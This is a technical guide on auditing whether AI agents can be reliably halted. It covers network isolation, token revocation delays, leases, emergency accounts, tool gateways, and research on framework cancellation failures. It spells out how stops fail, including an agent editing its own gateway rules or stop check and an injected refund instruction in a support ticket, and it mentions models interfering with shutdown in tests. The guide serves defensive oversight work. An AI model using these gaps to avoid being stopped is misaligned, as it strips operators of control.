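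Logging and login services can have similar weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication after July 2026, and that its own red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave its models limited internet access. An auditor should therefore treat each exception to a network block as a possible route out, even if it allows connections only to an internal server.

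If the insurer's agent shares a name server or proxy with the company's call centre, an engineer can't switch off that service without also disrupting the call centre. The agent should have its own name server and proxy, limited to approved names and destinations, so that she can switch them off at any time.

### Out-of-band management

After shutting the agent's network, an engineer may still need to reach its machines to terminate them. Out-of-band management lets her reach the controls without using that network. In a data centre, this usually means connecting the servers' management controllers to separate switches with their own internet or mobile connection. Cloud customers can normally reach the provider's console from any internet connection, but some organisations accept console logins only from their own virtual private network (VPN), which may be down when the engineer needs it.

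The Facebook and Rogers outages showed how out-of-band access can fail along with the main network. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* describes Australian guidance on isolating critical systems. The guidance lists shared services that can connect apparently separate systems, including switches, storage, login directories, name resolution, digital certificates and the service that sets the clocks. Several of these also affect out-of-band access.

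| Hidden dependency | How it blocks the engineer | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | She can't find the device by name | A printed list of numerical addresses |
| VPN login | The VPN server is behind the network being shut | An entry point on another network |
| Identity provider | The backup route leads to the usual login page | Local accounts on the devices |
| Certificates and clocks | The device rejects a valid certificate or one-time code because its clock is wrong | A separate time source |
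| Telecoms company | The main and backup connections fail together | A second company with its own network |
| Stored instructions | The procedure is on an internal website | A copy kept offline |

A backup mobile modem may depend on the same telecoms company as the office connection, which is easy to overlook because the modem looks like a separate route. iTnews mentions a nationwide outage at Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, that interrupted calls and data on 8 July 2026. A company that used Telstra for both its office connection and its backup modem could have lost both.

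An out-of-band network can become a shared element of the two shutdown paths. If one login gives access to both the management controllers of every server and the firewall's management page, an intruder who steals that login can switch the agent back on and remove the network block. The insurer should use separate logins, and preferably separate networks, for the two paths.

### The NCSC's isolation levels

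On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents, ahead of formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends separating agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference services where possible. Agent execution is where the agent's code runs, supporting infrastructure would include its proxies and logs, and an inference service runs the model. If these are separate, an agent that takes over the machine running its code doesn't automatically control the logs or the model.

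The separation also gives operators another way to halt the agent. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the NCSC's warning that "pulling the plug" may take more than stopping the AI process, and its call for controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication with the model. An agent that loses its model can't choose new actions, but scripts it has already started will keep running.

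Heaton lists the four levels of network restriction that the NCSC describes. The NCSC's scale does not include the consequences for a halt shown in the right-hand column.

| Level | Network access | Consequence for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrestricted internet | The engineer has to block every route |
| 2 | Approved destinations only | Approved services may still offer a way out |
| 3 | Only the model's own service | Cutting one link removes both the model and outside access |
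| 4 | None, with the model inside the sandbox | There is no outside link to cut, so she needs a compute stop |

Level 4 gives an agent the least reach but removes the easiest way to disconnect it from its model. An operator can partly make up for this by running the model on a separate machine inside the closed environment, connected to the agent by an internal link that an engineer can cut. At Level 3, the operator also needs to check what the model's service offers, because some providers include web search or code execution over the same connection.

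For compute, Turner reports a similar scale, from an agent sharing a machine with other workloads without isolation to an agent running on dedicated hardware. Dedicated hardware makes a wide stop less disruptive, since cutting its power interrupts no other workloads.

Complete disconnection is expensive for a large developer. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams at sites around the world, and doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. For a smaller system, an external block and a separate management route may be better value. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in their sandboxes and recommends several layers of isolation. For shutdown, those layers also need different administrators.

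### Evidence to request for compute and network

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. For compute, an auditor can ask for the following.

| Evidence on compute | Finding that shows sharing |
|---|---|
| Effective permissions to terminate and create machines and to edit autoscalers | The agent or a firewall administrator holds any of them |
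| Log of a test halt, continued long enough for every restart mechanism to act | A replacement starts on any host, account or region |
| Roles attached to the agent's machines and containers | A role can create machines, edit networks or change the stop role |
| An attempt to start a container with access to its host's disk | The cluster accepts it |
| Deny policies and a list of people and programs with access to the management account | An agent, a pipeline or administrators of both paths have access |
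| Settings of the servers' management controllers | An operating-system administrator can add a user |

The network evidence should include tests run from inside the agent's sandbox, because a rule can look correct and still have no effect.

| Evidence on the network | Finding that shows sharing |
|---|---|
| Accounts that can edit each block, its labels and its routes | The agent can edit one, or one account can edit two |
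| Test of a new connection, an open connection and a name lookup during a block | Any of them reaches the outside |
| Every service the agent can reach during a block | A service forwards requests, or the stop command depends on it |
| Routes from the machines to the external device | A machine administrator can send traffic around it |
| Contracts, logins and addresses for out-of-band access | It uses the same telecoms company, VPN or identity provider as the main route |
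| Record of a halt carried out with the main network disconnected | The engineer needed anything on that network |

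## Separating identity access, revocation and emergency accounts

A separate network route to the firewall is of little use to an engineer who can't log in. Her login usually depends on the identity provider, which is probably the component that shutdown paths share most often, because it controls staff access to every console and often issues the agents' tokens too. An intruder who takes control of the identity provider can therefore lock out the responders and keep issuing tokens to the agent.

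### A separate issuer for agent tokens

The insurer can reduce this dependence by running two identity services. Staff keep the existing provider, I, while a separate issuer, A, supplies tokens to agents. The people who revoke those tokens sign in to A with its own login, La. If they signed in through I, an outage of I would still prevent them from revoking agents' tokens.

The table starts from the insurer's repaired design and counts only payments, because machine administrators can still route other traffic around the firewall.

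| Path | One identity provider | Separate agent issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator stop | I, O | I, O |
| Token revocation | I, R | La, A, R |
| Machine termination | Lm, M, C | Lm, M, C |
| Egress block | Lf, F, D | Lf, F, D |
| Tool-gateway stop | I, G | I, G, A |
| Size of smallest cut set | 3 | 4 |

A is on the gateway's list because whoever controls A can issue the agent a token under a new name. A gateway that blocks only the old name would let through calls made with the new token. The gateway could refuse every token from A during a halt, but that would also stop the insurer's other agents.

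The two services also need different administrators, recovery routes and machines. If the insurer ran A in cloud organisation C, an administrator of C could defeat both token revocation and machine termination, and the size would fall back to 3.

### Giving each agent its own identity

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, and that services refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. Shared credentials give a responder a reason to hesitate before revoking an agent's access. If ten agents share one account, an administrator can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the other nine. If an agent works under an employee's login, revoking its access may lock the employee out.

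*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what an agent's registry entry should contain, including the agent's owner, credential issuer, permitted tools and right to create sub-agents. An entry can be registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspending an agent withdraws its access but keeps its record. Responders need that record to find the agent's other credentials, and deleting the entry during an emergency could destroy it. The paper also recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, since its powers can grow without any change to its code.

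Organisations don't have to build all of this themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists several existing standards and products for identifying agents, including OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE and Microsoft Entra Agent ID. It notes that these tools can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The registry therefore needs to name a person as well as a team.

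A distinct identity doesn't stop someone from copying its credentials. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today mostly hold secrets that anyone can copy and use, often with broad access. The paper proposes keeping each agent's keys in hardware, with a separate key for each service. An intruder who controlled the machine could then misuse a key there, but couldn't take it elsewhere. Terminating the machine would stop further use of the key, although tokens already obtained with it might remain valid.

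### What revocation does to each credential

An agent usually holds several kinds of credential, and revoking one may leave the others working.

| Credential | Purpose | Effect of revoking it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Accompanies each call to a service | Services that check with the issuer refuse the next call | The same token at services that check it locally |
| Refresh token | Obtains new access tokens | The issuer grants no more of them | Access tokens it has already granted |
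| API key | Identifies the caller to one service, often with no expiry date | That service refuses the key | Keys to other services, or a second key to the same one |
| Cloud session | Gives temporary access to a cloud account | A deny rule blocks the session | New sessions, if the agent still has a role |
| Certificate | Shows that a program holds a particular key | The certificate's issuer lists it as revoked | Open connections, and services that don't check the list |

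Many services check access tokens locally by verifying the issuer's signature with the issuer's public key and reading the expiry time. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But revoking a token changes only the issuer's records. The token's signature is still correct, so a service that never checks those records accepts the token until it expires.

Revoking cloud sessions takes two steps. In AWS, an administrator can add a policy that denies any session issued before a chosen time. A virtual machine with a role attached can then request a new session, which the policy allows because it was issued after that time, so the administrator also has to remove the role from the machine.

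The order of revocation matters, because an agent that loses its access token but keeps its refresh token can replace it within seconds. A sensible procedure is:

1. Disable the agent's identity, so that the issuer grants it nothing new.
2. Revoke its refresh tokens and then its access tokens.
3. Clear any decisions about the agent that gateways have cached.
4. Delete its API keys at every service that issued one.
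5. Remove its cloud roles and block its existing sessions.
6. Revoke its certificates and close its open connections.
7. Check each service's log to confirm that it now refuses the agent's calls.

### A revocation delay of 65 minutes

Suppose an issuer gives an agent a 60-minute access token, and an administrator revokes the agent's access just afterward. A gateway that checks tokens locally keeps accepting the token until it expires at minute 60. If the gateway also caches each approval for 5 minutes and last checks the token just before it expires, it can keep allowing calls until minute 65. At 20 calls a minute, the agent can make 1,300 calls after the administrator revokes its access.

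In general, if an agent makes r calls a minute, its token lasts L minutes and the gateway caches decisions for c minutes, then

calls after revocation ≤ r × (L + c).

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests a budget of the same form, which multiplies the agent's rate of operations by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time a revocation takes to spread.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Calls at 20 a minute |
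|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token checked locally, decision cached for 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 1,300 |
| The same, but the cached decision expires with the token | 60 minutes | 1,200 |
| 5-minute token checked locally, decision cached for 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 60-minute token checked with the issuer, answer cached for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 |

These figures assume that revocation also prevents the agent from renewing its token. If it doesn't, the delay has no limit. Some services also accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, to allow for differences between clocks. In every case, a rate limit reduces the number of calls the agent can make during the delay. At 2 calls a minute, the 65-minute delay would allow 130 calls.

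The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about cached authorisation decisions and recommend that a central service authorise every request. This makes revocation fast, but it also adds another component that the shutdown paths share. If the central service fails, the result is safe as long as other services refuse any call it hasn't approved. It is more dangerous if an intruder takes control of the service, because they could approve everything the agent requests. The service's administrators should therefore not be able to control the firewall or the machines.

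### When a revocation doesn't reach every gateway

A service that relies on notices from the issuer can't act on one it never receives. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice, and receives an acknowledgement that the notice has arrived. The receiving system then stores the notice, every gateway enforces the revocation, and no forbidden effect occurs during a stated period. A console may report success after the third or fourth stage, when the notice has been delivered but the agent may still be working.

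Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this on 16 machines rented from AWS. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. In the faulty condition, a firewall rule prevented one receiver from passing the notice on. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but of the 225 calls, 112 reached its gateways, which allowed them all. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again when the researchers repeated the experiment on a second set of machines. When the notices arrived normally, none of the 225 calls succeeded.

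The 50% failure rate doesn't generalize beyond this test, because the researchers assigned about half the calls to the faulty receiver. They also ran an existing AI agent on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. With the fault in place, the gateways allowed 344 calls after the revocation, and the agent produced 145 effects. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

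An administrator should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway and then check the services themselves for new activity. If a gateway sends no confirmation, the administrator has reason to block its network connection.

### What Okta's kill switch leaves to the administrator

To use Okta's kill switch for AI agents, an administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already holds work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them.

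As of June 2026, nothing triggered this switch automatically, even when an agent broke a policy or behaved abnormally. Okta told customers who wanted a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It planned automatic triggers but had not released any.

The path therefore includes the three settings, the alert, the person who receives it and that person's Okta login. An outage at Okta could block every manual step. The switch also has no effect on an API key that another company issued to the agent. If several agents use the same authorisation server, disabling it stops them all from renewing their tokens, so an organisation should give its riskiest agents a server of their own.

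An auditor can time a full shutdown exercise from the alert until the last service refuses the agent. If staff need 12 minutes to disable everything and the tokens then stay valid for another 60, the stop takes 72 minutes.

### Credentials that outlive the agent

An agent may have passed on its authority before anyone revokes it. A sub-agent can hold its own token, and a scheduled job can run under a service account that the administrator doesn't associate with the agent. The agent may also have authorised an outside service, such as a calendar or file-storage company, to act on its behalf. That service holds its own refresh token, which may keep working for months.

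The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise letting agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and a record of the delegation chain behind it. No credential should outlast the one that created it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that each refer to a parent token. A service can follow these references back to the original grant, so revoking one token also disables those below it. The check takes longer with each level of delegation.

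Agents can also receive authority from more than one source. Suppose the insurer's claims agent and its reporting agent both delegate work to a document reader, which uses a translation agent. If an administrator withdraws only the claims agent's grant, the reader can still work for the reporting agent. Revoking everything below the claims agent would stop the reader and the translator for the reporting agent too, which *VERA* calls over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, occurs when, for example, an organisation revokes access for its own agents but misses one that another company runs.

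VERA treats delegations as links in a graph, G. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid links connects it to an original grant. If reach(G) is the set of agents with authority, withdrawing link e should remove authority from exactly

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which means the agents that had authority before the change and have none after it.

The researchers recorded 500 runs of small agent workflows and replayed them with individual links withdrawn. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had valid authority from another source. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link stopped that agent in all 320 cases, while VERA's method always preserved it. In another 880 cases, some of the agents that should have lost authority were at a different organisation, and revocation limited to the first organisation always missed at least one agent. The researchers designed the workflows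 themselves, so these counts don't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

Revocation can also fail when an administrator withdraws several links at once. If the insurer withdraws both grants to the document reader, software that checks them one at a time revokes nothing, because the other grant still appears valid during each check. In tests on randomly generated graphs, checking links one at a time missed at least one agent for about 21% of the groups of links. The software has to remove all the withdrawn links from the graph before it calculates which agents have lost authority.

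VERA's precision is useful for routine changes, such as the end of a project, but in an emergency it is usually better to stop more than necessary. If the claims agent has been following an attacker's instructions, it may have passed them to the document reader. The reader's second grant doesn't make it safe, so the insurer should suspend the reader too and restore it after an investigation.

### Checking that no old authority remains

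A service may still act on a request it authorised earlier, even when every credential no longer works. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes three conditions. Future-use closure means nobody can use a grant to obtain new authorisations. Effect closure means existing authorisations can no longer cause an effect the organisation would reject. Quiescence means all the work has stopped.

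Santos-Grueiro found that in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages, a request authorised before a revocation could still write data after every server had applied the revocation. Santos-Grueiro then added a gate that blocks new requests and reports completion only once earlier ones have finished. This fixed the problem for the one type of write the gate was built for. NATS, another messaging system, can report that no messages are waiting when a program has yet to act on one it has already received.

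Zhu and Wang extend the problem to agents that use several services, and define a condition called root-scoped quiescence. It relies on four terms:

- A root is an original authorisation, such as a manager's approval of a task.
- A cut is a permanent record that retires the current version of a root, so that nobody can issue new authority under it.
- A carrier is anything that can preserve the old authority, such as a token, a queued message, a timer or a reservation.
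- A fence is a rule that makes a receiving service reject work under the retired version.

Root-scoped quiescence holds when every receiving service has a fence, records account for all relevant work accepted before the fence, and no carrier can produce a new effect under the old root. Work with a second valid authorisation may continue only after the system explicitly moves it to that authorisation. The condition covers only one root, so other processes may still be running, and it doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions.

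The procedure first records the cut. Each service then installs its fence, searches for carriers and returns a signed report. These reports aren't enough on their own, because two services can each report an empty queue while a message is in transit between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give each transfer a unique number and require a matching receipt.

There are three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete, and "not quiescent" means it shows some remaining authority. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or conflicting, such as when a service never replies. Waiting longer doesn't turn an indeterminate result into a successful one.

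Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases, and each gave the result they had specified. Eleven produced a verdict: six quiescent, three not quiescent and two indeterminate. The fence survived a restart and also stopped a process that had loaded its records before the cut. A separately written checker's output matched all 17 results, and the checker rejected 44 deliberately altered records.

These results show only that the software follows its own rules. The proof assumes that the organisation has listed every service the agent can affect and that those services report accurately. An unlisted payment provider could still act after a verdict of "quiescent". Many commercial services also offer no way to install a fence or list unfinished work, so the verdict for a real agent would often be indeterminate.

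The three verdicts are useful even without the rest of the protocol. After a test halt, an auditor can ask each service's owner whether the service holds unfinished work from the agent and whether it would reject that work. If an owner doesn't know, the answer is indeterminate, and the organisation shouldn't record the agent as stopped.

### Leases that end access by default

A lease is a short-lived credential that expires unless its issuer renews it. Responders can stop an agent by withholding the next renewal, even if they can't reach its machines. Zhu and Wang cite a 1989 paper by Gray and Cheriton that used leases for shared files, and a 2026 proposal by Deochake that ties agents' credentials to a regular signal.

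The issuer should renew an agent's lease only if a person or monitor has recently confirmed that the agent may continue. The agent then loses access if the monitor fails or the person withdraws approval.

A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but makes it more vulnerable to outages of the renewing service. The table assumes that services don't cache decisions beyond the lease.

| Lease | Renewed every | Outage the agent always survives | Longest delay once renewals end | Calls at 20 a minute |
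|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 300 |
| 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,200 |

With a 15-minute lease, the agent has 10 to 15 minutes left when an outage begins. The insurer could use a 5-minute lease for the agent that pays claims and a 60-minute lease for one that drafts letters. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests tokens that last about five minutes and warns that renewing them delays the agent's work.

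An outage of the service that renews leases could stop every agent at almost the same time. The insurer can run a second copy, but each copy needs a key for signing leases, which gives an intruder another place to steal one.

An intruder who controls the issuer can keep renewing leases, so the insurer could make its payment gateway require both a token from A and a fresh permit from a second issuer with different administrators. An intruder would then have to control both issuers to keep the agent working, and the agent would stop if either issuer were lost. The second issuer also doubles the agent's exposure to outages. If each issuer is unavailable 0.1% of the time and their failures don't overlap, at least one is unavailable for about 86 minutes in a 30-day month, though the agent would keep working through the shorter outages.

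Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. Someone who can set a service's clock back can make it accept an expired lease, so Zhu and Wang count expiry as evidence only if the service has an authenticated source of time. An agent shouldn't be able to use a lease to create an API key that outlasts the lease. The insurer can enforce this by allowing its agents to create credentials only through A.

### Emergency accounts that can only stop

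A lease expires without anyone logging in, but most other ways of halting the system require a person with a working account. Responders therefore need an emergency account for when the normal login fails. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI agents doesn't cover emergency accounts, so an organisation could follow all of it without having one.

The emergency account has to exist on the component that carries out the halt. An account inside the identity provider helps when a faulty access rule has locked everyone else out. It doesn't help when the identity provider is down, and an intruder who controls that provider can delete it. The insurer therefore needs local emergency accounts on the firewall, at the cloud provider and at the agent issuer.

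Many emergency accounts have full administrator rights, which are useful for repairing a broken system but dangerous for a shutdown path. If one account controlled both the machines and the firewall, anyone who stole it could disable two of the insurer's shutdown paths. The insurer should create a separate account for each path, with permission only to stop the agent. Someone who stole one of these accounts could stop the agent unnecessarily but could not reverse a legitimate stop.

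With that limit, one person can safely hold each stop-only account. The insurer may still need a few emergency accounts with wider powers for repairs, and it should split custody of those so that nobody can use one alone. For example, one person could keep the hardware key, a small device that proves who is signing in, while another knows its PIN.

Split custody reduces reliability somewhat, as does a two-person rule for stopping. If each custodian is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are reachable only 81% of the time. If each half has two custodians with a copy each, both halves are available 98% of the time. This requires registering a spare hardware key and storing it in a different building.

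Hardware keys are better than passwords for emergency accounts because a fake login page can't collect them and nobody can copy them from a document. Every use of an emergency account should alert several people, including someone who can't use the account. The alert shouldn't depend on the identity provider or the company's email, because an intruder may already control them.

After each use, someone other than the user should change the PIN, check which keys the account accepts and review everything the user did with it. Otherwise a person who needed the account once could keep access to it indefinitely. The insurer should also test each account every few months, and after any change to its login rules, by using it to halt a test agent while the identity provider is blocked. The test should go beyond logging in because an account that still accepts logins may have lost its permission to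 terminate machines.

### How an emergency account rejoins the shared system

An emergency account can be separate when an engineer creates it and gradually lose that separation through ordinary administration.

| Connection | How the account rejoins | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery email | Whoever opens the mailbox through the identity provider can reset the password | Turn off email recovery and use a spare key |
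| Password vault | Staff open the vault through the normal login | Keep the credential in a safe |
| Device management | The service that controls staff laptops can wipe or take over the one used in an emergency | Keep a dedicated laptop outside that service |
| Staff directory | An automatic clean-up disables accounts that don't match an employee | Exempt the account and set an alert for changes |
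| Login policy | A new rule for all accounts requires the usual phone app | Exempt the account and test it after each change |

Device management is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the login. A hardware key verifies who signed in, but software on the laptop can then issue commands in that person's session. If one service manages every responder's laptop, an intruder who controls that service could interfere with several shutdown paths at once.

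The insurer's case shows how much damage a shared vault can cause. Suppose the insurer's emergency accounts have full administrator rights and need only a password. The table starts from the design with a separate agent issuer.

| Change | Example of a smallest cut set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer stores each emergency password separately | I, A, M, F | 4 |
| It moves the machine and firewall passwords into one vault | I, A, vault | 3 |
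| Staff begin opening the vault through the identity provider | I, A | 2 |
| Someone adds the agent issuer's administrator password | I | 1 |

Each change looks like good practice, and none alters the diagram of a normal halt. Once all of them are made, an intruder who takes over the identity provider can open the vault and use its passwords to defeat all five paths. Requiring a hardware key for each account would prevent this, as long as nobody stores the accounts' recovery codes in the same vault.

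## Separating tool and control access

The insurer's vault joined its shutdown paths together by storing their passwords in one place. A tool gateway also stores credentials in one place, but it does so to keep them away from the agent. Without a gateway, the insurer's agent would hold separate keys for its payment provider, email service and claims database. With one, it holds only a token for the gateway. A payment then takes four steps:

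1. The agent sends the gateway a request to pay a claim, along with its token.
2. The gateway checks the token, the agent's right to use the payment tool and the limit on the amount.
3. The gateway adds the payment provider's key and forwards the request.
4. The gateway records the reply and passes it to the agent without the key.

MuleSoft's gateway fetches each key from a vault when a call needs it, so developers put only a reference to the key in their programs. Staff can then replace a key without changing any agent. But anyone who can read a key in the vault can call the service without going through the gateway.

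### Stopping at the gateway or at each service

Suppose the agent uses twelve outside services, and disabling a key takes five minutes at each.

| | Gateway stop | Revocation at each service |
|---|---|---|
| What staff do | Change one setting | Sign in to twelve services |
| Time for one person | About a minute | An hour |
| What it blocks | Calls that pass through the gateway | Calls that use the disabled keys, by any route |
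| Effect on other agents | None, if the gateway can tell agents apart | They stop too if they share the keys |
| Who can reverse it | Gateway administrators | Each service's administrators |

An engineer should stop the gateway first and then revoke the keys, starting with those that could do the most damage. Revocation still works if an intruder controls the gateway, but it is a separate shutdown path only if staff can sign in to the services without the gateway's identity provider.

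Some gateway stops affect far more than one agent. MintMCP's *operational controls* describes a single switch that rejects every tool call in an organisation, whether from an agent or a person. Existing sessions fail on their next request. The administration page stays available, so an administrator, or an intruder with that administrator's login, can turn the switch off.

### Requests that still complete

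A gateway can block the next request but can't recall one it has already forwarded. If an agent makes r calls a minute and each takes w minutes to complete, about r × w calls are in progress at any moment. At 20 calls a minute and 30 seconds each, that is 10 calls.

| Request when the gateway stops | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Waiting at the gateway | The gateway can refuse it |
| Forwarded, with no reply yet | It usually completes, even if the gateway closes the connection |
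| Accepted for later, such as a payment in tonight's batch | It goes ahead unless staff cancel it at the service |
| Failed and due for another attempt | The gateway can drop the retry, but the service may already have acted |
| Standing instruction, such as a monthly payment | It repeats until someone deletes it |

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, also treats stops as not retroactive. A later refusal doesn't show that anyone reversed an earlier effect.

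MuleSoft offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts off the agent's traffic at once. A hard stop is better for an agent making wrong payments, but it can leave the insurer unsure which payments went out. Staff should compare the gateway's log with the payment provider's records before restarting the agent, or it may pay some claims twice. They also need their own credential for the provider, because if the agent's key is the only one, revoking it leaves them unable to cancel the payments waiting in tonight's batch.

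### Two ways around the gateway

A gateway stop fails if the agent holds a second credential that the outside service accepts. This could be an old key in a settings file, a key the agent created earlier, or the login of an employee whose browser the agent operates. At the insurer, an unrecorded payment key would also defeat token revocation, because the agent issuer didn't create the key and can't cancel it. Two of the five shutdown paths would then no longer stop payments, and the smallest cut set would shrink from 4 to 3.

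An auditor can look for a second credential by comparing the payment provider's records with the gateway's log. A payment that appears only in the provider's records bypassed the gateway. The insurer can also set its firewall to allow payment traffic only from the gateway, so that a second credential would not work from the agent's machines.

The stop also fails if the agent can change the gateway's configuration. For example, the insurer might store the gateway's rules in the same code repository as the agent's prompts. If the agent has permission to edit its prompts, it may also be able to add a rule that restores its own access. A gateway may also offer its administrative functions as tools, which the agent can call to change the gateway. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* recommends layered shutdown systems over a single switch, but more layers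 don't help if the agent can edit them too.

The insurer's audit could easily underrate this fault, because the smallest cut set still has four elements when the gateway stop is excluded. Its size doesn't change because capturing the identity provider already defeated both the gateway and orchestrator stops. But the number of four-element combinations that defeat every path rises from 36 to 54. An auditor should therefore report any path the agent can defeat by itself, even if the size of the smallest cut set hasn't changed.

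### Stops at the control layer

| Component | How it can halt the agent | What may defeat the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Ends the agent's tasks and starts no more | Tasks missing from its records |
| Job queue | Hands out no more jobs | Jobs that workers have already taken |
| Feature flag, a setting that running software reads | Switches the agent off | An old copy of the setting, or software that doesn't check it |
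| Deployment pipeline | Installs a version with the agent disabled | The next automatic deployment |
| Monitor | Triggers one of the other stops | A danger it doesn't recognise, or a missing log feed |

Many queues give a job to another worker if the first doesn't confirm within a set time that it has finished. Ending a worker's process can therefore cause a second worker to repeat the job. An engineer should first freeze the pipeline so that it doesn't restore the old settings, then pause the queue, and then end the processes.

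Feature flags are convenient, but they may not stop an agent immediately. If the agent's software reads the flag once a minute, the agent can keep working for up to a minute after an engineer turns it off. If the software can't reach the flag service, it may keep using the last value it received, "on". For payments, the insurer should make the software default to "off" when it can't reach the service.

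These components often share an account or a pipeline. The insurer should at least prevent the orchestrator's service account from editing the flags or the monitor's alarm thresholds.

A person should also be able to trigger every halt, because monitors miss attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in every run, caught eight in every run, and caught the other twelve only in some runs. One successful test of a monitor is therefore weak evidence that it will raise the alarm next time.

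### Why the stop belongs outside the agent's software

Many agents run in a loop that chooses an action, carries it out, checks for a stop command and starts again. A stop command sent during a slow action has to wait until the action finishes. If the program hangs, it never reaches the check, and an agent that can edit its own code can remove the check. A stop enforced at the gateway or by the operating system doesn't depend on the loop.

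TechTarget likewise recommends keeping the kill switch outside the agent's reasoning loop. Its claim that an agent will ignore a stop command if it can is too strong, since only some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. TechTarget also warns that a network fault can block an external stop, and suggests that the agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with the control software.

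### What "Stop Means Stop" measured

Developers often build agents on a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the agent's loop and provides controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks to see whether these controls prevent actions from taking effect. The main tests used small fixed programs with no AI model, so the results depended only on the framework.

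| Control | What still happened | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | A parallel action took effect during the pause | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
| Resume after approval | An action completed before the pause ran again | LangGraph and its JavaScript version |
| Cancel a run | A tool call already under way took effect after the cancellation | All six |
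| Time limit | The action took effect after the reported timeout | LangGraph, its JavaScript version and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI, which asks for human review only after a tool has run, had a different fault with time limits. It reported a timeout only after the late action had finished.

The cancellation result matters most for shutdown. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread kept running after the caller was notified of the cancellation. Three of these frameworks did cancel tools written to allow interruption. Whether the stop worked therefore depended on how the tool was written, which the person stopping it probably wouldn't know.

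The approval fault depends on how the developer arranges the workflow. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as an approval request, but on a parallel branch, ran during the pause. All 363 actions placed after the approval waited. Developers can avoid the fault by putting every risky action after its approval, though LangGraph doesn't require this.

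Khan then had four models plan tasks, with 300 runs each. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a risky action took effect while LangGraph was waiting for approval.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

This happened every time a model proposed the risky action together with a harmless one, largely because Khan's workflow put the approval and the risky action on separate branches. How often models proposed such pairs is more informative, but Khan had chosen three tasks likely to produce them. In a separate check on customer-service tasks written by others, 71 groups of tool calls included a risky action, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o sometimes issued two risky actions together.

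An attacker can make the fault more likely. When Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The refund went out during the pause after all 121 such proposals across four models.

Khan also found thirteen public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after cancellation. None described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it, so the evidence for that fault comes from Khan's own tests.

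Moving to Temporal, more robust software that records completed steps so that work can resume after a crash, stopped the earlier action from being repeated. But a parallel action still ran during an approval pause, and a tool that sent no regular signal to Temporal still took effect after cancellation. Neither result contradicts Temporal's documentation.

### An external gate and its limits

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each action before a tool carries it out. It holds actions that need approval and refuses those that have been rejected or belong to a cancelled run. It also recognises repeated actions by a label that stays the same across attempts. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. It added about a millisecond to each action that changed data.

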